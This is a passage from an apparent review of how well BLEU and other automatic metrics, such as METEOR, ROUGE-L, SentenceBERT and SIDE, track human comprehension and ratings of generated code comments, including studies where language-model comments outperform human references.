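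The evidence for even this small difference is weaker than p = 0.029 suggests. The statistical test treated the answers as independent, but each participant gave three answers about the same method with the same summary. An analysis that allowed for this might well give a p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

Excluding answers may also have biased the results in the other direction. The design called for 1,350 answers, and Stapleton and colleagues analysed 1,100, 564 with machine summaries and 536 with human ones. They dropped answers that took over 30 minutes, were irrelevant, or were incomplete, and they counted "No clue" as incomplete. If bad summaries led more people to give up, dropping those answers would hide some of the harm.

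Stapleton and colleagues don't break down their results by experience because they had too few participants who weren't undergraduates. They deliberately chose newer developers because they suspected these developers would be more sensitive to documentation than experienced ones. The difference might therefore be even smaller among senior programmers.

### A weak correlation with BLEU

The results section contains weak positive correlations between participants' performance and both BLEU and ROUGE. The p-values are very small, which is evidence that the correlations exist, despite the abstract's statement that performance "showed no correlation" with these metrics. Taken at face value, the results mean that BLEU accounts for about 2% of the variation in how well participants ranked on their answers.

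Even the weak correlation is uncertain. The p-values match a sample of 564, the number of answers given with machine summaries, but answers based on the same summary share one BLEU score, and there were only 50 methods. With 50 independent data points, a rho of 0.14 would have a p-value of about 0.33 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.40. BLEU could therefore be useless or modestly helpful as a guide to comprehension, but a strong relationship is unlikely.

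Differences between methods could also produce a positive correlation between BLEU and correct answers, even if nobody read the summaries. A simple method tends to have a predictable comment, which a network can match closely, and questions about the method are easier to answer. A better test would show different readers different summaries of the same method, some with high BLEU scores and some with low ones, but Stapleton and colleagues had only one machine summary for each method.

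They also tested only one generator, so their correlations don't show whether BLEU ranks competing summarisers correctly. Their one comparison between human and generated summaries does fit the assumption behind BLEU. Participants did slightly better with the human summary, which would score 100 by definition because it is the reference.

### Comments compared with no comments

Every participant saw a summary with every method, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than no summary. If comments have little effect on such tasks, the gap between good and bad ones will be small too.

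Other experiments comparing commented and uncommented code have had mixed results. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1981 experiment in which experienced programmers answered questions about a Fortran program significantly better when it had comments. *Commenting source code* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a much larger experiment, published in 2018, in which Sebastian Nielebock and colleagues gave small programming tasks to 277 people, mostly professionals. Comments had no significant effect on correctness, and the professionals' advantage over novices was especially clear when there were no comments.

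The average may hide large differences between pieces of code. Abdelsalam and colleagues asked 20 students to work out what 12 short Java programs would print. Half the students saw each program with comments on nearly every line, and the other half saw it without comments. For a program that lists prime numbers, comments raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 100% and cut the average time from 339 to 189 seconds. For a program that finds a peak in an array, the share fell from 70% to 30%, and the average time rose from 191 to 272 seconds. On a score that weighted correctness and speed equally, the effect of comments ranged from −30% to +34%.

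Some of that spread must be chance, since the fall from 70% to 30% is a difference of four students. But if the effect does vary this much, 50 methods are a small sample. Stapleton and colleagues had about nine people read each method, four or five for each version of the summary, which is too few to tell which methods benefited from a better summary.

### Why a rating can't replace a comprehension test

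Stapleton and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of human and machine summaries, even though participants gave better answers with the human ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove readers saw the two as equal. The study was designed to collect one rating but three answers per method, so the comparison of ratings probably had less data, which would make a small difference easier to miss.

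The near-zero correlation between ratings and answers is better evidence that the two measure different things, but it isn't conclusive either. A reader may rely heavily on the summary of a difficult method, rate it as helpful, and still answer badly, or may ignore a good summary because the method is easy. Both patterns would lower the correlation, even if readers could reliably tell a good summary from a bad one for the same method.

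There is still good reason to expect a gap between ratings and understanding, because a rating records the reader's impression, and a reader whom a comment has misled usually doesn't know it. A reader can easily see that "returns true if the list is not empty" is wrong for the one-line `isEmpty` method, but spotting a similar mistake in a 50-line method may require the understanding that the comment was supposed to provide. A fluent, confidently worded comment can therefore get a high rating and leave the reader with a false belief about the code.

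Other experiments had similar results. According to Wilson, participants in the 2018 study overestimated how much comments had helped. The students tested by Abdelsalam and colleagues also rated comments as helpful but did not consistently do better with them. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites an experiment by Jürgen Börstler and Barbara Paech in which comments made code seem more readable, whatever their quality.

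Ratings show which comments developers would accept, and a careful rater may notice an error that none of the test questions covers. But a study that collects only ratings can't establish that one summariser helps people understand code better than another.

### Comments written by language models

Stapleton and colleagues found that human summaries work better than those from a small neural network from 2019, but later evidence suggests that this no longer holds. In *COMCAT*, Grandel, Andersen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that divides a C or C++ file into pieces, decides what type of comment would help with each, and has ChatGPT-3.5 write it. Two of the researchers had worked on Stapleton's 2020 experiment, and the team took its short-answer questions from the same list. They tested 15 students and 15 professionals, who saw each piece of code with either its original comments or the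 generated ones.

| Task | Correct with human comments | Correct with generated comments | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 72.38% | 86.46% | <0.001 |
| Writing code | 66.67% | 82.22% | 0.097 |
| Debugging | 75.6% | 75.6% | – |
| All tasks | 71.90% | 83.88% | <0.001 |

This difference is much larger than the one in 2020, and it favours the generated comments. Grandel and colleagues found no significant effect on the time taken or difference in benefit between more and less experienced programmers. They suggest that debugging didn't improve because the generated comments describe what the code does rather than what it is intended to do; a comment generated from faulty code may just describe the fault.

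The human and machine comments differ in number as well as wording. The tool documents every function, whereas programmers had documented only 18.42% of the functions in the data. Readers may have done better because they had more explanation, and a person asked to comment the code as thoroughly might have matched the tool. Still, the result shows that adding such comments can be more useful than leaving a typical repository as it is.

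The result also undermines the assumption that the human comment is the best possible one. BLEU would have penalised the generated comments for differing from the human comments, which helped readers less.

In a separate survey, 32 other developers preferred the tool's individual comments to human ones 66% of the time on average. The tool's comments therefore did better on both preference and performance, as one might expect when the difference is large. But these are averages, so they don't show that a reader can tell which particular comment will help.

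A more recent experiment found no such benefit from generated comments. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result meets some condition. Participants saw a function with its documentation and an assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. About four in five of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, usually written by GPT-3.5. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even accurate ones didn't significantly improve participants' judgements.

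Incomplete comments did some harm. One such comment described an assertion that checked that a list was sorted and had no duplicates, but it mentioned only the sorting. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none. That difference could be chance, but they were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A missing condition may be only a word or two, so leaving it out lowers a comment's BLEU score only a little.

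Kaufman and Murali chose comments that were exact or defective in particular ways, so their results don't show how often a model's comments mislead people in practice. They also tested explanations of assertions, and understanding an assertion is a narrower task than understanding a whole method.

The form of an explanation may matter as much as its content. *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short AI-written explanations to newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in their code editor. The test did not include human comments or uncommented code for comparison.

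No published experiment appears to compare comments from a current language model with both human comments and no comments by measuring how well people understand the code. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Abdelsalam and colleagues still list comparing automated and human comments as future research. Some of the newest work concerns model-written code rather than comments. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel (2026) found that 35 participants solved a comprehension task 20% faster on average for code they had written themselves than for code they had generated by prompting. Researchers still usually check automatic scores for comments against human judgement, and *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* applies the same standard in its review.

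## How closely BLEU follows human ratings of comments

Comprehension tests take a lot of work, so researchers more often check BLEU by asking programmers to rate comments. *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) tested whether differences in systems' scores match differences that people see. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque and colleagues) looked for the metric that best matches people's judgments of how similar a generated comment is to its reference. *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality* (Hu, Chen and colleagues) collected separate ratings for aspects of quality such as fluency and usefulness. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) reused Roy and colleagues' ratings to test SIDE, a metric that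 compares a comment with the code instead of with the reference.

| Ratings collected by | Raters | Material for each rater | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 226 researchers and practitioners | six comments on each of six Java methods | 0 to 5 for conciseness, fluency and content adequacy; 0 to 100 overall |
| Haque and colleagues | 30 professional Java developers | comments on 210 Java methods | four levels of agreement, for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and similarity |
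| Hu and colleagues | 15 professional developers and 9 graduate students | four comments on each of 50 Java methods | 1 to 5 for six aspects of quality |

The generated comments all came from neural networks that were trained to imitate reference comments and that predate today's large language models. A large language model is more likely to describe a method well in words that differ from the reference, so BLEU may follow human ratings of current output less closely than these studies suggest.

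### The metrics that compete with BLEU

METEOR matches single words between the two texts, counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and gives more weight to recall (how much of the reference the output covers) than to precision. The metric chrF compares runs of characters instead of runs of words, so "sorts" and "sorted" partly match. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE from the previous section, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

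The other metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each word of the output with the closest word in the reference, and combines the results into an F-score. SentenceBERT gives each sentence one embedding, and researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between the output's embedding and the reference's as the score.

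### How large a gap between systems people notice

Developers of a new summariser usually present a one-point BLEU gain over an old one as progress. Roy and colleagues tested whether people would agree. Their participants rated the output of five summarisers, along with the original comments, without knowing which was which. The researchers then compared the difference between two summarisers' metric scores with the difference between their human ratings. A metric is a reliable substitute for human raters if people prefer the summariser with the higher score.

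Gaps of less than two points did not reliably correspond to better comments under any of the metrics. For gaps of two to five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU was still unreliable. Many published gaps are this small, including those between the three neural models that Gros and colleagues list for FunCom2.

A small gain in an average can come from very few comments. If two comments in every hundred go from sharing nothing with the reference to matching it exactly, and the rest stay the same, the average BLEU score rises by two points. On a test set of many thousands of methods, such a gain may well be statistically significant. That means it would probably recur on similar data, but readers might still not notice it.

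METEOR and chrF probably do better because they are less sensitive to exact wording. If a summariser writes "deletes" where the reference has "removes", BLEU counts no match for that word or for any longer run of words that includes it. METEOR can accept the synonym, while chrF has a smaller advantage because it helps with different forms of one word but not with synonyms.

Hu and colleagues' results show what can happen within these ranges. They tested three systems that write comments for methods and three that write commit messages, which are short descriptions of a code change. The BLEU and METEOR scores below are corpus-level.

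| System | Output | BLEU | METEOR | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re2Com | comments | 21.06 | 16.04 | 2.80 |
| Hybrid-DeepCom | comments | 21.01 | 15.87 | 2.26 |
| Code2Seq | comments | 15.56 | 14.43 | 1.32 |
| NNGen | commit messages | 16.42 | 14.03 | 2.28 |
| NMT | commit messages | 14.19 | 12.99 | 2.14 |
| PtrGNCMsg | commit messages | 12.31 | 11.94 | 2.42 |

Re2Com and Hybrid-DeepCom have nearly the same BLEU score, but raters found Re2Com's comments clearly more useful. A gap of less than two points is therefore not evidence that two systems are equally good. Code2Seq scores only 1.6 points below Re2Com on METEOR, but its comments got less than half the usefulness rating of Re2Com's.

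For commit messages, BLEU ranks PtrGNCMsg last, four points behind NNGen, although raters found its messages the most useful. NNGen copies the message of a similar earlier change, much like the search engine that did well in the tests by Gros and colleagues. PtrGNCMsg can copy words from the change itself, which made its messages less fluent but more informative. METEOR also scores PtrGNCMsg below NNGen, by 2.1 points, so a gap just above the threshold doesn't guarantee that raters will prefer the higher-scoring system. However, the two systems' usefulness ratings differ by only 0.14, and commit messages are a different task from the one that Roy and colleagues studied.

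The two-point threshold is best used as a reason to distrust small gains. It comes from only five older summarisers of Java code, and it applies only when both scores are calculated with the same formula.

### Similarity to the reference

Haque and colleagues studied single comments instead of whole systems. Their 30 developers averaged 9.3 years of Java experience, and each worked through all 210 methods in about three and a half hours. For each method, a developer saw the code with either the reference comment or one from a simple neural summariser, and rated that comment's accuracy, completeness and conciseness. The developer then saw the other comment too and rated how strongly they agreed that the two were similar.

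Two randomly chosen developers gave the same similarity rating 46% of the time and differed by one level 42% of the time. The researchers averaged the ratings for each comment before comparing the averages with the metrics. The table gives Spearman's rho for some of the metrics they tested, and its last row treats the developers' similarity ratings as a metric.

| Metric | Similarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
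|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Human similarity rating | – | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

BLEU does fairly well in the first column, where its rho of 0.72 is close to the 0.75 that Shi and colleagues found for the best version of BLEU when their annotators also rated similarity to the reference. SentenceBERT does better because it can recognise a paraphrase. In one pair from the data, "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event" share only the word "the", so every overlap metric scores them low, but Haque and colleagues consider them clearly similar in meaning.

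SentenceBERT was trained on large amounts of ordinary text, from which it could learn that "shutdown" and "exits" are related. Haque and colleagues also built an embedding metric from part of a code summariser trained only on code and comments. This metric had a rho of 0.56, the lowest of any type of metric they tested.

ROUGE-L closes most of the gap between BLEU and SentenceBERT without using embeddings, so BLEU's weakness here comes partly from its formula and not just from its reliance on exact words. Comments average about a dozen words, and one different word in the middle can stop up to four 4-grams from matching. ROUGE-L skips the different word and still counts the matching words after it.

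Haque and colleagues recommend SentenceBERT for comparing single comments with their references, but they advise researchers to keep reporting corpus-level BLEU. They tested only sentence-level scores and say their results may not apply at corpus level. They also want new results to be comparable with old ones. The first reason is sound, but it isn't evidence that corpus-level BLEU works, and Haque and colleagues refer readers to Roy and colleagues' warnings. The second reason holds only when the old and new results use the same data set and formula, and the audits described earlier found that they often don't.

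Researchers have been slow to follow even the first half of the advice. In *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025) checked ten papers from 2024 that introduced new summarisers. Six used only word-overlap metrics, three added an embedding metric, and one used only human evaluation.

### Similarity and quality are different questions

BLEU looks like a good measure of whether a comment matches what a programmer once wrote, but a mediocre measure of whether the comment is true of the code. In the table above, its rho falls from 0.72 for similarity to 0.45 for accuracy, even though the same developers rated the same comments. Every other metric falls by about as much, so the same caution applies to all the metrics that use a reference.

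A better measure of similarity would hardly help. Even a metric that reproduced the developers' similarity ratings perfectly would have a rho of only 0.55 with accuracy and 0.53 with completeness, and SentenceBERT is already at about that level. (Haque and colleagues also report a Kendall's tau of 0.72 between similarity and accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with a rho of 0.55, because tau is normally the lower of the two, but their text calls the relationship "only moderate", which fits the rho.)

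The references limit how closely BLEU can follow human ratings. On average, the developers disagreed that the references were accurate, rating them 3.05 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). The generated comments got 2.64. The references did better on completeness, with 2.47 against 2.85. For example, the reference for one method, `buildSpatialQueryString`, mentioned the syntax of a particular search plugin. The network generated "build a query from the given string", which mostly rephrases the method's name. Developers rated the generated comment as more accurate but less complete, and a single similarity score can't show both differences.

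Robinson and Kummerfeld compared the same metrics with Haque and colleagues' ratings of similarity and Roy and colleagues' ratings of overall quality. They were mainly testing language models as judges, which a later section covers. They report Spearman's rho for metrics including SIDE and voyage-code-3, a newer embedding model.

| Metric | Similarity to the reference | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
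| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| voyage-code-3 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| SIDE | 0.32 | 0.38 |

SIDE, which ignores the reference, ranks last of the six metrics on similarity but second on quality, so anyone choosing a metric by similarity alone would reject it.

The text accompanying the table calls BLEU the best overlap metric for overall quality, but the figures put METEOR slightly ahead, so the order of those two is uncertain. On the similarity ratings, BLEU and ROUGE-L have much lower values than the 0.72 and 0.80 that Haque and colleagues obtained from the same data, possibly because the implementations differ. The table's two columns also come from different raters and different comments, so the change in the question raters answered may not explain the whole drop from the left column to the right. The drop within the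 study by Haque and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of the question, because only the question changed there.

### Which aspects of quality the metrics track

Hu and colleagues asked raters to judge each comment against the code on six aspects: naturalness (grammar and fluency), expressiveness (how easy the comment is to read), adequacy (whether it leaves out information), conciseness (whether it includes unnecessary information), usefulness to developers, and help in understanding the code. Each of the 200 methods had three generated comments and a reference comment. Six people rated each comment without knowing its source.

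The table gives Pearson's r, a correlation that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The last row shows how well individual raters agreed with each other.

| | Naturalness | Expressiveness | Adequacy | Conciseness | Usefulness | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| METEOR | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
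| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Between raters | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

BLEU and the other metrics barely correlate with human ratings of naturalness, but a correlation is hard to detect when the ratings vary so little. The three systems averaged between 4.42 and 4.60 out of 5, close to the references' 4.73. The weak correlation would matter more for a summariser that often wrote broken sentences.

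The last four columns amount to roughly one finding, because the raters seem to have recorded a single overall opinion of each comment's content four times. Ratings of adequacy and usefulness had a correlation of 0.96, and ratings of usefulness and understandability had one of 0.99. The metrics correlate moderately with these ratings, METEOR more strongly than BLEU.

METEOR's emphasis on recall may be the reason. Some raters told Hu and colleagues in interviews that they marked a comment down if it lacked important keywords. METEOR lowers the score for each reference word that the output leaves out, while BLEU penalizes omissions only through its brevity penalty.

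METEOR's 0.74 for adequacy isn't comparable to the raters' 0.81, because the researchers compared METEOR with the average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than any one person's. If individual raters agree with each other at 0.81, a new rater would agree with the average of six at about 0.88. The gap between METEOR and a human rater is therefore larger than the 0.07 difference in the table.

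These correlations are also much higher than those for overall quality in the previous table. Hu and colleagues dropped raters who disagreed with the others and excluded cases with poor references, where comparing with a reference is most misleading. The remaining references were good, since references averaged 4.28 for usefulness even before this exclusion. The systems also differed widely in quality, and big differences are easier to rank.

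When the researchers split the comments by rating into bad, middling and good, the correlations dropped sharply. The correlation between BLEU and usefulness was r = 0.16 among the bad comments, 0.05 among the middling ones and 0.32 among the good ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any correlation shrinks when the items become more alike. But the drop still means that BLEU can help separate a very good comment from a useless one and is little help in choosing between two mediocre ones.

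Even that broad sorting has exceptions. The method `goFromRetiredToDead` changes an entry's status from retired to dead. Re2Com's comment began correctly with "attempts to transition the entry from", then named two wrong statuses and a wrong occasion for the change. Its ROUGE-L score was 66, and its unsmoothed BLEU works out at about 36, but all six developers asked about the comment found it of minimal use. A commit message about updating a plugin to version 2.1 had a BLEU score of only 7 because its wording differed from the reference, but raters found it very helpful.

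Hu and colleagues contrast their results with machine translation, where Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.96 between BLEU and human judgement. But that figure is a correlation across a handful of whole systems, so it isn't comparable with one across single comments.

### Comparing the comment with the code

SIDE avoids the problem of bad references by not using any. Mastropaolo and Di Penta started with MPNet, a language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on Java methods from CodeSearchNet. They used contrastive learning, where each training example combines a Java method with a suitable comment and an unsuitable one. Training moves the method's embedding closer to the suitable comment's and away from the unsuitable one's. SIDE scores a new comment by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the method's, which ranges from −1 to 1.

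The suitable comment in each triplet was the one the programmer had written. In 164,923 triplets, the unsuitable comment came from another method. These pairs were easy to tell apart because a random comment is usually about something else. The researchers therefore added 61,001 harder triplets, using comments from inside the method that were on the right subject but described less than a quarter of its statements. The harder triplets barely changed the results, so SIDE may have learned mainly to check whether a comment is on the right subject.

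To find out what SIDE adds, Mastropaolo and Di Penta computed 40 metrics for the generated comments that Roy and colleagues' participants had rated. They removed metrics that the others could predict and used the remaining ten together in a statistical model to predict 5,201 human evaluations. With every score rescaled to run from 0 to 5, a one-point increase multiplied the odds of a higher adequacy rating by 1.63 for SIDE and 1.11 for SentenceBERT. The only version of BLEU among the ten, which counts single words, did not significantly predict any of the four ratings.

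BLEU added nothing once the model had the other nine scores, but it may still be related to quality. The study reports these odds but no simple correlation between SIDE and the ratings. Robinson and Kummerfeld report a rho of 0.38 between SIDE and overall quality. That is significantly better than the best overlap metric's result, but still low enough that SIDE ranks comments quite differently from people.

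The second most informative metric, far simpler than SIDE, is the percentage of a comment's words that also appear in the code, allowing for a difference of one letter. Its figure for adequacy was 1.37. If a comment mentions a cache and the code has none, this measure is enough to cast doubt on the comment. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from comparing the comment with the code.

Like the comprehension study by Stapleton and colleagues, the analysis treated related data points as independent, even though many people rated the same comments. SIDE's lead over BLEU is large enough that it would probably hold up under a stricter analysis, but the smaller effects might not.

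Four examples that Mastropaolo and Di Penta chose show how the two types of metric can make up for each other's errors. In one, the programmer's comment said only that the method was not yet documented. The generated comment described the method well, and people rated it 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its overlap scores were low, but its SIDE score was 0.91. In another, the generated comment was identical to a poor reference, so its overlap scores were perfect, but its SIDE score was 0.15 and raters agreed that it was bad.

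SIDE was wrong in the remaining two. It gave 0.87 to a comment that was correct but too general to be very useful. The reference-based metrics scored that comment lower because it lacked an example that the reference contained. SIDE also gave a low score to a comment that people liked and that shared many words with its reference. Mastropaolo and Di Penta recommend using both types of metric.

### Opposites and other small errors

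Haque and colleagues point out that BLEU gives every word the same weight, so it deducts as much for writing "remove" instead of "delete", which is harmless, as for writing "add", which makes the comment false. Embeddings clearly help with the harmless change. They may not help much with the harmful one, because they reflect how people use words, and people use "add" and "delete" in very similar sentences. Even the pair about shutting down an application and exiting an event, which should score as similar on this view, involves two different objects.

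Raters care about such errors. In the study by Hu and colleagues, they gave one generated commit message a low usefulness score solely because it described adding a cache to a build when the change had disabled the cache.

The rating studies can't show how well embedding metrics detect these errors, because they used the comments that summarisers produced and didn't add any that reversed the meaning of the reference. A metric could have a rho of 0.82 with human similarity ratings and still score "returns true if the list is not empty" close to the maximum against a reference without the "not", as long as such cases were rare in the sample. SIDE's training gives no particular reason to expect it to do better, since its unsuitable comments came from other methods or described part of the right one, and none was a correct comment with its condition reversed.

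## Generated comments that readers prefer to the reference

BLEU treats the reference as the best possible comment, so only an exact copy gets a full score. Large language models often write comments that readers prefer to the reference, but BLEU penalizes these comments for differing from it.

A group at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil has measured this twice. In the first study, *Using Large Language Models to Document Code* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new Javadoc comments for 23,850 classes and methods from three large Java projects. Javadoc is Java's standard form of documentation, and its comments can run to several sentences and describe each parameter separately. The median smoothed BLEU score was 27.

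Two of the researchers then compared 709 of the generated comments with the originals. A comment got 4 if it was equivalent to the original, 3 if it needed minor changes, 2 if it needed major ones and 1 if it was not equivalent. They gave 22.4% of the comments a 4+, which meant that the comment matched the original and added useful information. For methods, the median BLEU score rose from 18 for comments graded 1 to 33 for those graded 4, then fell to 20 for those graded 4+. Spearman's rho between grade and BLEU was 0.25 without the 4+ comments and 0.08 with them.

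GPT-3.5 might have seen some of the original comments in training, so for the second study in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) used only files created after the models' training cut-off. They drew 142 classes and 273 methods from the same three projects and replaced the 6% of original comments that they judged inaccurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a comment for every item, but the two raters graded only GPT-3.5's. They judged 27.7% of its comments superior to the originals and 58.8% at least equivalent.

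| Grade | Share of comments | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (entirely incorrect) | 2.7% | 25.85 | 33.33 | 30.57 |
| 2 (needs major changes) | 17.1% | 33.06 | 31.58 | 31.01 |
| 3 (needs minor changes) | 21.4% | 29.07 | 41.18 | 40.55 |
| 4 (equivalent) | 31.1% | 34.24 | 55.07 | 49.97 |
| 4+ (superior) | 27.7% | 18.92 | 58.06 | 47.11 |

(The scores are medians.)

The superior comments have the lowest median BLEU score of any group, below even the entirely incorrect comments. Only about 11 comments were entirely incorrect, so that gap could be chance. But the top two grades, superior and equivalent, each contain more than 100 comments, and the superior ones score 15 BLEU points lower. Over the whole sample, Spearman's rho with the grades was −0.28 for BLEU, 0.49 for ROUGE-L and 0.30 for METEOR.

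The choice of metric also affects which model appears best. GPT-3.5 had the highest median BLEU score (28.97, against 26.28 for GPT-4o and 25.00 for DeepSeek-V3), but the order was reversed under ROUGE-L and METEOR. Guelman and colleagues conclude that the newer models write better comments. This is plausible, but nobody rated those models' comments, so the conclusion rests on metrics that the same study describes as no substitute for human judgement.

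Two members of the research team gave the grades, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54). The team doesn't report hiding which comment came from the model. *LLMCup* (2025) describes a test in which seven graduate students rated pairs of comments on recently changed Java methods without being told which comment a language model had updated and which a programmer had. The model's comments scored higher for consistency with the code (4.14 against 3.81 out of 5) and barely higher for helpfulness (4.42 against 4.37).

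### Why a better comment loses points

BLEU has no separate penalty for long outputs because every extra word already lowers precision. Suppose a model describes the `isEmpty` method from the first section as "returns true if the list is empty and throws a NullPointerException if the list is null". The second half is correct, and a programmer might well need it. The comment contains the whole reference, "returns true if the list is empty", but its four precisions are 7/16, 6/15, 5/14 and 4/13, and its BLEU score is 37, compared with 71 for the false comment "returns true if the list is not empty".

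BLEU also can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. If the model had named the wrong error, `IllegalArgumentException`, the score would still be 37.

The effect is strongest when the reference is very short. In the 2024 study, the original comment on one class was "A simple PropertyDescriptor". GPT-3.5 wrote 62 words, beginning "A class representing a simple property descriptor" and then listing the information the class holds, its parent class and its methods. The raters graded this 4+, but its BLEU score was 7.21. Leaving aside formatting tags, a 62-word comment could match at most three words of that reference. Another generated comment claimed that a method replaces every value in a map, when the method only throws an exception. The raters graded it 1, but its BLEU score was 14.55, twice that of the first comment.

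METEOR and ROUGE-L penalise extra words less. METEOR's median is only slightly lower for the superior comments than for the equivalent ones, which fits its emphasis on recall. Guelman and colleagues describe ROUGE-L as oriented towards recall. If they computed recall alone, extra words would not lower the score. Both versions of the comment about `isEmpty` would score 100, and so would a comment that copied the reference and added irrelevant text. ROUGE-L's better agreement with the raters may therefore come from ignoring additions rather than from rewarding useful ones.

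Correct comments also lose points when the reference is outdated, but removing bad references only partly helps, because an accurate reference can still leave out most of what a reader would like to know. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) found that METEOR and similar metrics followed human judgement more closely on a subset of high-quality data, but still less closely than a language model's grades did. The Minas Gerais group had also removed inaccurate references before it obtained the results in the table.

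### Replacing the references with model-written comments

If models write better comments than programmers, researchers could use the models' comments as references. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* by comparing the two kinds of comment, then training a model on each.

For the comparison, the researchers used 4,985 Java methods from a version of TL-CodeSum. Six language models and three smaller networks trained on the data set each wrote a one-sentence comment for every method. The researchers capped the language models' output at 30 tokens to keep it near the length of the human comments.

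BLEU can't grade a reference against itself, so they used two reference-free metrics. One is the share of comments that a classifier flags as inconsistent with the code. The other is the MRR when each comment is used as a search query to find its own method among 1,000 candidates. Thirty-six students also rated all the comments on 357 of the methods for naturalness, consistency with the code and usefulness, without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows some of the results.

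| Source of comment | Average words | BLEU | Flagged as inconsistent | MRR | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCS (trained network) | 8.72 | 21.55 | 31.84% | 0.56 | 3.29 |
| SIT (trained network) | 8.68 | 22.54 | 23.65% | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Programmer (the reference) | 11.76 | – | 15.05% | 0.82 | 3.48 |
| StarCoder2 | 13.80 | 14.59 | 3.95% | 0.88 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.22 | 12.91 | 1.30% | 0.96 | 3.96 |
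| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.44 | 11.24 | 0.52% | 0.97 | 4.03 |

GPT-4 Turbo came last of the nine systems on BLEU and first with the raters, who put all six language models above the programmers.

The two reference-free metrics support the raters, but both may favour the models' style. The classifier's accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of comments that match their code, yet it flagged only 0.52% of GPT-4 Turbo's, so it may be reacting partly to how models phrase comments. A comment scores well on the search test if it restates what the code does in similar terms. A comment that explains why the method exists might be more useful to a programmer but harder to match to the code.

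Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about two million new comments for CodeSearchNet, at a cost of roughly $2,000. They trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on the new version and another on the original, and tuned and tested both on five tasks. In the table, both copies had the same data for tuning, so only the initial training differs. (CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU for program code.)

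| Task | Measure | Original comments | GPT-3.5 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing comments | similarity of embeddings | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| Writing comments | MRR | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| Writing code from a description | exact matches | 22.00% | 22.10% |
| Translating Java to Python | CodeBLEU | 48.28 | 52.38 |
| Translating Java to Python | exact matches | 2.57% | 2.60% |
| Fixing short buggy methods | exact matches | 21.41% | 21.24% |
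| Detecting code with the same function | F-score | 0.946 | 0.943 |

The new comments helped with comment writing and translation but made no real difference to fixing bugs or detecting equivalent code. The gains are clearest on MRR and CodeBLEU. The share of exact matches hardly changed on any task in the table.

The gains were much larger when the researchers also replaced the descriptions used for tuning. Exact matches on writing code rose to 30%. But GPT-3.5 saw the target code when it wrote the new descriptions, so they may reveal more of the answer than a programmer's request would. Some of the scores for writing comments also used GPT-3.5's comments as the references, which favours a model trained to write like GPT-3.5.

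Model-written references may well be good training data and can replace outdated comments, but a metric that compares outputs with them still penalises comments that are better than the reference. The students already preferred GPT-4 Turbo's comments to GPT-3.5's, and both models are now several generations old.

### Padding and false details

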